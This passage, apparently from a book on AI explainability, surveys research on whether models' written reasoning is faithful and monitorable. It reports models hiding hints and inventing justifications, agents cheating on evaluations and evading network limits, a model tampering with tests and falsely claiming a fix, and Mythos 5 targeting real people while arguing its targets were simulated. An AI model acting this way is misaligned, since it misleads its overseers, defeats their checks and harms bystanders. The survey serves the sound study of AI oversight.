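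For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest as not new enough, because directions drawn from human games described them too well. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained. Many of the rejected ones were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the low figure doesn't show that people couldn't understand them.

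Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to start regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional chess principles.

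So people could learn concepts from beyond the human level, but nobody had put those concepts into words. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples, which few other people could match. Simulatability improved, but a grandmaster could find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so some of the gain may also have come from general practice with AlphaZero's style.

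### Models in numbers and models in statements

A robot that learns from cameras has no rulebook like AlphaZero's. In 2022 LeCun proposed that such systems use a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the system sees into a list of numbers, s. A predictor P then estimates the list for the next moment, given an action a:

ŝ = P(s, a)

Training reduces the distance between ŝ and the list the encoder produces from what actually happens next. (LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues analysed, is one way to train the encoder.) The system never has to predict pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. What remains should be the stable, predictable features of a scene, much like Wentworth's natural abstractions. But training doesn't name these features or give each one its own coordinate.

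Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on under 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in labs where it had not been trained. Its encoder turned a photograph of the goal into a long list of numbers, and the system searched for movements whose predicted result had similar numbers. If an engineer asked why the arm had moved left, the faithful answer would be that moving left was predicted to bring the numbers closer to those of the goal, which would hardly help her predict what the arm would do with a different object.

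Researchers can recover some of what the numbers represent. For an earlier image model, I-JEPA (2023), Meta's team trained a separate network to turn predictions into pictures. They generated several pictures from the same prediction and attributed only the shared features to I-JEPA, since the second network could have invented the rest. The pictures showed, for example, the back of a bird in the right pose. This lets a person inspect a prediction, but it doesn't show which parts of the prediction affected a plan. It's also unclear whether an interpretation of one such model would apply to another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) investigates whether world models that predict the effects of actions converge on similar representations, and calls the question largely unexplored.

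Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, described earlier, would instead state its causal theories explicitly and weight them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

If the system favours short theories in the usual way, each extra bit of length halves P(theory). A theory ten bits longer than its rival must then make the data 1,024 times as probable to be equally credible. Good theories should also include causes that a mere pattern leaves out, such as intensive care in the pneumonia records.

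Only small pieces of this approach exist so far. In 2022 Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to generate causal diagrams roughly in proportion to their probability, and tested it on measurements of eleven molecules in human immune cells. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the world model as a Python program and revises it when its predictions fail. They tested it on simple grid puzzles and household planning tasks. People had already named the molecules and the objects in the puzzles, so neither system had to learn its concepts from camera images.

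In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the full design. The design's theories would need hidden variables that nobody has measured, and their names could mislead readers in the same way as the labels in a concept bottleneck model. The network that gives the final answers would only approximate what the theories imply, so an error in the approximation could produce an answer that did not follow from the theories cited, which would make the explanation unfaithful. Researchers could check for this by working out the theories' implications separately, which is feasible for eleven molecules but much harder for theories as long as the Linux kernel.

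## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Scientist AI's explicit theories exist only in small prototypes, but many language models already write out reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models to produce a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. The third premise of the hopeful argument is that this text shows how the system reached its answer. If it does, people can read the explanation without probing the network's internal activity.

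Developers introduced written reasoning to raise accuracy, because models solve more hard problems when they write out their steps. If those steps also produce the answer, accuracy and explainability can improve together. But the text may be plausible without explaining the answer if the network reaches that answer in some other way.

### Why writing the steps raises accuracy

In an invented party game, forty children each hold a card with another child's name on it. Whenever a whistle blows, the child with the parcel passes it to the child named on their card. A language model sees all the cards and has to say who has the parcel after 25 whistles.

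Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network passes information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Looking up one card takes at least one layer and perhaps several, so unless the network uses a shortcut, it may run out of layers before it reaches the 25th whistle.

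Writing gets round this limit. The model writes "Omar", the name goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the network can now look up Omar's card. It writes "Bea", looks up Bea's card, and so on. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest possible chain of operations, each depending on the one before, grows from about L to about

L × T

In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues concluded in 2025 that long enough chains of reasoning have to pass through the text, where an observer may be able to read them. In the parcel game, the list of names is both the model's working and a faithful explanation of its answer. If someone changed "Bea" to "Lin" halfway through the list, the model would continue from Lin's card and probably finish with a different child.

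If a user asked the same model for the capital of France and its reasoning, it might write three sentences about French history before answering "Paris", but it would have given the same answer without them. That text only justifies an answer the network had already reached, whereas the text in the parcel game is part of the computation. Both kinds of text can look equally careful, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

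### Hints that the text leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues devised the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. They gave the model questions with hints that would influence its answers but were not good reasons for them. In one version, the model first saw several solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The team tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the hints pointed to wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

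One question was whether it was plausible that Wayne Rooney, an English footballer, "shot from outside the eighteen", meaning from outside the penalty area. Without the hint, the model recognised this as part of football and answered that it was plausible. After examples in which (A) was always correct, it chose (A), "implausible", and wrote that the phrase was not common in football. Someone who read this explanation would think that the model lacked the football knowledge to answer correctly, although it had done so without the hint.

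Those models wrote short explanations and had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a different option, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, the team checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

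These figures cover only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, and they measure how often the written reasoning mentioned that hint. They don't mean that 75% of Claude's written reasoning was false.

Leaving out a hint is different from inventing a justification, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out, and Chen and colleagues found models doing both. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers almost every time, but in most versions they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong option instead.

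The models also mentioned hints less often on a set of very hard science questions than on an easier, more general set. A model can copy a hinted answer in one step, however hard the question is, so it doesn't need to write out any reasoning to reach that answer. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it.

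### Cutting and editing the text

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the chain of thought rather than the question and checked whether the model's answer changed too. In one test, they cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue writing from there, and compared its final answer with the original. A model that relied on its written steps to solve the parcel game would name the wrong child if the text stopped early or contained a wrong name.

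The results varied greatly with the task. When the team removed the text, the model changed more than 60% of its answers to a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% on some other tasks, including a set of easy school science questions. The team also replaced the text with a row of dots to test whether the extra tokens alone helped the model compute its answers, but the dots didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the text hardly affected accuracy either, so the exact choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information.

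Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without its written reasoning. On most tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on the text more than the larger ones did. In addition problems, where the team could control the difficulty, larger models also depended on the text less on any given problem, and models depended on it more as the problems got longer.

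The measure mainly shows whether a model needs its written reasoning, although people have often cited this result as evidence that larger models write less faithful reasoning. If a large model can add four numbers without writing anything, a correct sum it writes out is still correct, even though the model didn't need to write it. Oliver Bentham and colleagues showed in 2024 that the measure closely tracks accuracy, and they questioned whether it measures faithfulness at all. The models tested are also old and were not trained to reason at length, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. It still matters that one model can need written steps for a task that a stronger model can do without them.

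### Hints that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments do not distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. A network does many calculations at once, and a readable text has to leave most of them out. The text may omit a hint and still correctly name other steps that led to the answer.

A repeat of the hint experiment used three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, another gave the answer in metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning texts were unfaithful for every model, hint and set of questions.

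Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the texts that had failed. The first replaced the whole text with three dots, much as Lanham and colleagues had done, and counted the text as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% passed in many combinations of model, hint and question set, and 60% passed in one. The second test retrained the network to forget a single written step. If the model then gave a different answer without writing out any reasoning, the step had probably matched something that the network relied on. For the smallest model, at least half of the texts they could test this way passed, whichever hint and question set they used. One of the other models did better on the first test and worse on the second, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

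A hint can shape a model's written reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned. Suppose a model is asked whether a coconut floats. Without a hint, it writes that coconuts drift across oceans and answers yes. When the question adds that a professor thinks the answer is no, the model writes that coconuts are heavy and have dense shells, and answers no. It doesn't mention the professor, but it may have cited the heavy, dense shells only because the hint had already steered it toward "no".

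To separate the two ways the hint could have worked, let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Call the text about oceans "old" and the text about shells "new". Then

direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose the model answers "no" 10% of the time with the old text and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises this to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 points. Giving the model the new text without the hint raises it from 10% to 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. In this example, the hint works mostly by changing what the model writes.

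Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects, using only texts that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every small model and set of questions. The indirect effect tended to be larger than the direct effect when black squares marked the answer, and smaller when the metadata gave the answer. The texts therefore didn't always just justify an answer the model had already settled on. Results were broadly similar for two larger models, including a reasoning model, but the reasoning model's text sometimes made the answer in the metadata less likely.

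This corrects a common reading of the hint experiments, but it doesn't make the texts good explanations. Someone who reads about heavy shells learns something that led to the answer, but not that the professor's opinion prompted that reasoning. They would therefore wrongly expect the model to give the same answer when nobody mentions a professor. The triage assistant could pass the test with dots in the same way. Suppose the woman's arrival by ambulance led it to write "low oxygen, chest pain", and it then based her rank on that text. Deleting the text would change her rank, but the nurse still wouldn't know that the ambulance had influenced it.

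Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models often omit hints because they can't fit everything into one text. They let each model answer many times and measured the chance that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. For one small model given the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 texts. But repeated attempts would raise this figure even if each mention were a matter of luck. If a model mentions the hint in a fraction r of its texts, independently each time, the chance is

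1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 13% and k at 16, this is 89%. The authors reply that extra attempts hardly helped with the other two hints in the small models, and they take this as a sign that the professor's hint was different. But a mention rate near zero would produce the same flat result. Chen and colleagues also found that Claude's texts were longer on average when they left out the hint, which makes lack of space a less likely explanation for reasoning models.

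The language model that checked for mentions of the hint also missed about two thirds of them, so some of the texts labelled unfaithful did mention it. The paper's two other tests were repeated on texts that contained none of the hint's words and led to the same conclusions. The paper argues that failing to mention the hint can't prove written reasoning unfaithful, but it doesn't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

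### Misbehaviour that needs written steps

If a model writes out only the steps it can't do without writing, making a hint harder to use should make the model reveal that it used the hint. A Google DeepMind team tested this prediction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour too difficult for the model to manage without written steps. For example, a hint might require a calculation instead of giving the answer. The models then exposed their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a similar result that year with clues too complicated for models to use without writing.

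The DeepMind team also tried to get models to hide what they were doing from an observer who read the text. Models could learn to do this only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the observer. Written reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence about long, difficult plans, but much weaker evidence about influences that take no reasoning to act on, such as a user's opinion, a patient's race or an ambulance.

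This difference has led some safety researchers to focus on monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. An observer can learn from a model's written reasoning that it is planning to steal a password, even if the text omits some of what influenced the model. But a text that omits the postcode is useless to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether her postcode counted against her.

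### Legibility and coverage

Even if a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, a person may not be able to follow that reasoning, because the model could use an invented shorthand or skip steps that a reader would need. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures to detect this. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

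Their scoring instructions include several texts in English for one question about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The model's final answer is 5 in each case.

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and does every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gives only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
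| Gives the complete reasoning, then rejects it in favour of an invented law | 4 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

The fourth text gets full marks because an observer can find the reasoning behind the correct answer, even though the text later contradicts it. The German text scores 0 for legibility because Emmons and colleagues assume that the person who asked the question is the first to check the reasoning and will need it in their own language.

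To test the scoring, the team damaged good texts. When they encoded the words or translated them into a fictional language, legibility scores fell to half the maximum or lower. When they removed important steps, coverage scores fell while legibility often stayed high. They then scored five models from 2025 on difficult problems in science, mathematics and visual puzzles. They excluded wrong answers to measure the openness of a model's reasoning separately from its ability, since a model that cannot solve a problem may write confused text.

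Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower scores had various causes. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and some of its texts lacked most of the necessary calculations. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step without marking it as a guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave a different solution from the one its reasoning had supported.

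These high scores support the hopeful argument for problems that the models couldn't solve without writing. They don't show that the texts were faithful. Emmons and colleagues say nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly. A pupil who copied an answer and then wrote out the textbook derivation would get full marks on both measures. A model is less likely to do the same on hard problems, because it probably needs the derivation to get the answer.

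The scores have other limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, and a capable reader may not notice a gap that would stop an ordinary one. Scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results, but both models come from the same company. The scores also leave out wrong answers, which may be the ones people most want explained. The results describe models from 2025, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in newer models.

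### Reading the reasoning of agents

Tests of agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, gave less favourable results than the exam questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five cheated. Their methods included looking up answers online and getting round network restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Often the chain of thought contained no reasoning about breaking the rules, and some models wrote hardly anything before the step in question. This fits the evidence from hints, because looking up an answer takes little planning. When a model did consider whether an action was cheating, it sometimes went ahead anyway. In those cases, an observer could have spotted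 the cheating by reading the chain of thought.

Reading the written reasoning can still improve oversight. Exame describes tests in which reading the reasoning let an automated checker find problems it had missed when it saw only the agent's actions. But in one AISI simulation, adding the full written reasoning made an automated checker miss more violations.

Written reasoning could mislead a reader by arguing for whatever the agent is about to do. AISI found signs of this in Anthropic's Mythos 5 after agents running on the model attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will use. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the researchers gave the model a summary of its work up to that point and let it continue. They then repeatedly edited the summary to make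 clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

These edits did not make the model attack less often, as they should have if it had been weighing the evidence in its written reasoning. The model justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, and it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Random errors would have included both mistakes. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

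## Why better predictors need less written reasoning

A language model has to write out its reasoning only when it can't finish a task in a single pass through its layers. If a newer model can do more in one pass, it can write less for the same task, which leaves people less reasoning to read. This is the most direct way greater accuracy can make a system harder to explain.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons why a reasoning model's plans tend to show up in its text. First, the model needs to write to do hard tasks, a need that disappears once it can do them without writing. Second, training can lead it to write out its steps on easier tasks too, though new training methods can change that. The researchers therefore called monitorability promising but possibly fragile, and asked AI developers to consider it when making design decisions.

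### Perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and, for reasoning models, to write a chain of thought before answering.

Perplexity measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that came next,

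perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Apart from the units, loss is the same as the average code length discussed earlier in connection with compression.

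In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexities for its models, measured on internal code it had kept out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These small differences are averages over every token. Much of a computer program is easy to predict, so most of the improvement probably came from a minority of hard tokens.

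*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If he is right, OpenAI's models at first became more accurate largely by writing more, and have since also improved by predicting better. Better prediction can reduce the amount of reasoning people have to read.

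### How a better predictor comes to write less

No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can do without writing intermediate steps. Researchers can express it as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%.

Pretraining improves no-CoT capability because a lot of text gives results without showing the working. Suppose the training text includes records of many parcel games like the one described earlier, each listing the forty children's cards, the number of whistles and the child who ended up with the parcel. A model that can't follow the cards gives the right child a probability of about 1/40, so its perplexity on that name is about 40. The model can't write out intermediate steps first, because pretraining scores its prediction of the next token. It has to follow the cards within its layers,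 or find a shortcut, to bring the perplexity close to 1. Training for lower perplexity therefore rewards computation that never appears as text.

If a task takes S steps in sequence and the model can do k of them per token, it needs to write about

S / k

tokens. With 25 whistles and one card per token, the model writes 25 names, and a reader can check each pass of the parcel. A model that follows five cards per token needs only five names, so the text can leave out 20 of the 25 passes. A model that follows all 25 can simply write the answer.

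The strongest model might still write all 25 names because post-training taught it to. The list would be correct, but changing "Bea" to "Lin" halfway through might no longer change the answer. In that case the list, like the three sentences about French history before "Paris", would only justify an answer the network already had.

People also give stronger models harder tasks. With 200 whistles, the model that follows five cards per token would have to write 40 names, more than the weaker model wrote for 25 whistles. So better prediction shortens the text a given task requires, but not necessarily the text for the hardest tasks people attempt. The concern for oversight is that stronger models can do more tasks, including some harmful ones, without writing anything.

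### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and colleagues at the company published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of what makes written reasoning harder to monitor. It covered pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September.

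The team measured monitorability indirectly, using no-CoT capability and controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought when instructed to. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

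The result for reinforcement learning complicates OpenAI's more reassuring finding, reported in March 2026, that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and further post-training. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on which tasks and rewards developers use.

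Pachocki and colleagues warn that both measures are imperfect proxies. A model that could do without written steps may still write them, and a model that can change its text on request may never do so unasked. Low scores on both would be good evidence that the text contains the important steps, since the model could neither manage without them nor disguise them. High scores remove that evidence but don't show that a model is hiding anything.

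A month later, draganover (2026) gathered evidence on the first step of this argument in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models built from them. It argues that lowering perplexity reliably lets models do more work without writing out their reasoning.

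A correlation across models can't show the cause, because base models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and a network with more layers can perform more steps per token. But the parcel game gives a reason to expect such a link, and OpenAI's study also found one. Draganover wants every leading developer to publish its models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has also released perplexity scores.

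### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI had measured monitorability more directly eleven months earlier. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues used a second language model as a monitor. It read what the first model had produced and judged whether some property held, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer.

They built three kinds of test. In the first, as in the hint experiments, they changed the prompt and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. They told the monitor that the hint was present even when it wasn't, so it had to rely on the model's text to tell the difference. The second kind used problems with few possible solutions. For example, if a mathematics problem can be solved only with certain theorems, the monitor should be able to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.

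In the third kind, the result showed what the model had done. If a programming task is impossible and the program still passes its tests, the model must have tampered with something. In one such case, the model wrote that replacing the program's clock was "arguably cheating". In another, it tampered with the tests, wrote nothing about doing so and told the user it had fixed the problem.

The score multiplies two rates:

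score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor's score is the share of cases with the property that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and clears 95 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and calling everything a cheat scores 0.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because models misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts, which gives it a score of 0.98. If half of all attempts are cheats, 1% of its alarms are false. If one attempt in a hundred is a cheat, half of its alarms are false, although the monitor, the clarity of the text and the score haven't changed.

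The tests don't require the text to be faithful, and the scores depend partly on how capable the monitor is.

Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and monitors did much better when they saw only the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. In the UK AI Security Institute simulation mentioned earlier, however, the checker missed 51% of violations when it was given the full reasoning, compared with 19% without it, according to Exame.

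Scores generally rose with the length of the chain of thought. Longer reasoning puts more of the model's steps into text that the monitor can read. The team also added text by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. The monitor gained more from reading the reasoning the model wrote before its reply than from reading the reply alone. Scores were very low on a test of whether models were trying to please the user, perhaps because agreeing with someone takes few steps.

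During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little on average. But on some tasks that a model could do with little reasoning, the written reasoning got shorter as training went on and monitorability fell, as the account of no-CoT capability would predict.

### The monitorability tax

Longer reasoning usually makes a given model both more accurate and easier to monitor. The two goals conflict when a developer chooses between models of different sizes, because a larger network does more computation per token and can reach the same accuracy with less written reasoning to monitor.

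Suppose the model that follows five cards per token uses three times as much compute per token as the one that follows a single card. For 25 whistles, the larger model uses 5 × 3 = 15 units of compute and the smaller one uses 25 × 1 = 25. Their answers are equally good, but the smaller model uses two thirds more compute because it writes out the complete list of names.

To measure this trade-off, OpenAI pretrained a series of models using amounts of computing power that differed by a factor of up to about a hundred, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) varies how long each model reasons and compares the models at matched levels of ability. A developer could often replace a large model that reasoned little with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller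 model had much higher monitorability, but it was slightly less able and needed more computing power. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax.

OpenAI trained each model size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, which may have been chance. The comparison also left out the extra time users would wait. A company that answers millions of requests has an obvious reason to avoid the extra cost of having a smaller model reason for longer. On some tasks it wouldn't have that option, because no smaller model would succeed however long it reasoned.

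### Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also increase the computation per token without adding weights. A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times, instead of once, before it produces the next token, a design also called recurrent depth. If the block has L layers and each token passes through it R times, the longest chain of dependent operations over T tokens grows from about L × T to about

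L × R × T

If the model can look up a card in one pass through the block, it would need 25 passes to find the last child in the parcel game before writing any names, which would be latent reasoning.

A loop feeds the top layer's results back to the bottom layer without written tokens, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text. The argument still holds for long enough tasks, because the number of passes per token, R, limits how much the network can do between tokens. With 25 passes per token, the parcel game would need written steps again at 26 whistles.

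Draganover cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that GPT-6 Astra uses this design. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses the reports together with rumours that Astra hides its reasoning, and questions whether the design and the hidden reasoning are connected.

When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, a report published with the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than Sol at most output lengths. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, its outputs should have scored about as well as Sol's of the same length. The lower scores suggest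 that each token revealed less, as one would expect if the model did more of its work between tokens.

Other results were better. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Financial Express reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. However, Astra was generally harder to monitor than its predecessors when researchers told models to evade monitoring. If some of the warnings depended on reading the chain of thought, a model harder to monitor would trigger fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

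Gizmodo reports that OpenAI promised not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, but did not define the limit.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI's researchers and some outside critics disagree about why monitorability fell. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, said the drop was a by-product of more intelligent models and not of "architecture changes", which Gizmodo took to mean recurrent depth. The critics doubted his explanation because recurrent depth adds unwritten steps, which would make written reasoning less necessary. They also pointed out that newer training data may contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor written reasoning.

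The November study partly supports both sides. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitorability to fall as models become more intelligent, which agrees with Korbak. But they also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. Both can be true if looping helps in general but accounted for little of the difference between Sol and Astra.

A direct test would be to train a looped base model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity, give them the same post-training, and compare how well they perform without a written chain of thought. If the looped model did no better, Korbak's explanation would look right, and avoiding loops would not make models easier to monitor again. If it did much better, developers could choose a design without loops, which would need more written steps but would probably be less accurate or use more computing power.

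Pachocki has argued for slowing down until monitoring improves. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after Astra's release began, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In November he proposed that developers agree to set limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. No other developer was reported to have agreed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

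Outside researchers have questioned whether perplexity is good enough for this purpose. Developers split text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the perplexity. If a model gives the word "parcel" a probability of 1/4 as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Mowshowitz raises this problem and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent acceleration in OpenAI's figures is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

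Mowshowitz also objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, and Pachocki acknowledges in his own post that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. This is a serious gap if the aim is to limit AI progress in general, but it may be less of a problem for protecting monitorability. A limit on perplexity would restrict the kind of progress that lets models write less, while still allowing them to improve by writing more. It would not stop a developer from adding loops, unless the other measurements directly covered what models can do without written reasoning.

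### What legible text costs

Developers can also reward a model for writing text that people can follow, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek had first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read.

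For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The company reported that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people found the text easier to read. In a later test on a smaller model, mathematics results stayed about the same and coding results fell slightly. The finished R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with 71.0% for R1-Zero, so other improvements to its training outweighed any loss. The benefit was also limited, because a text entirely in English can still skip steps or leave out what influenced the answer.

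In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured a larger loss of accuracy when they tried to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging them.

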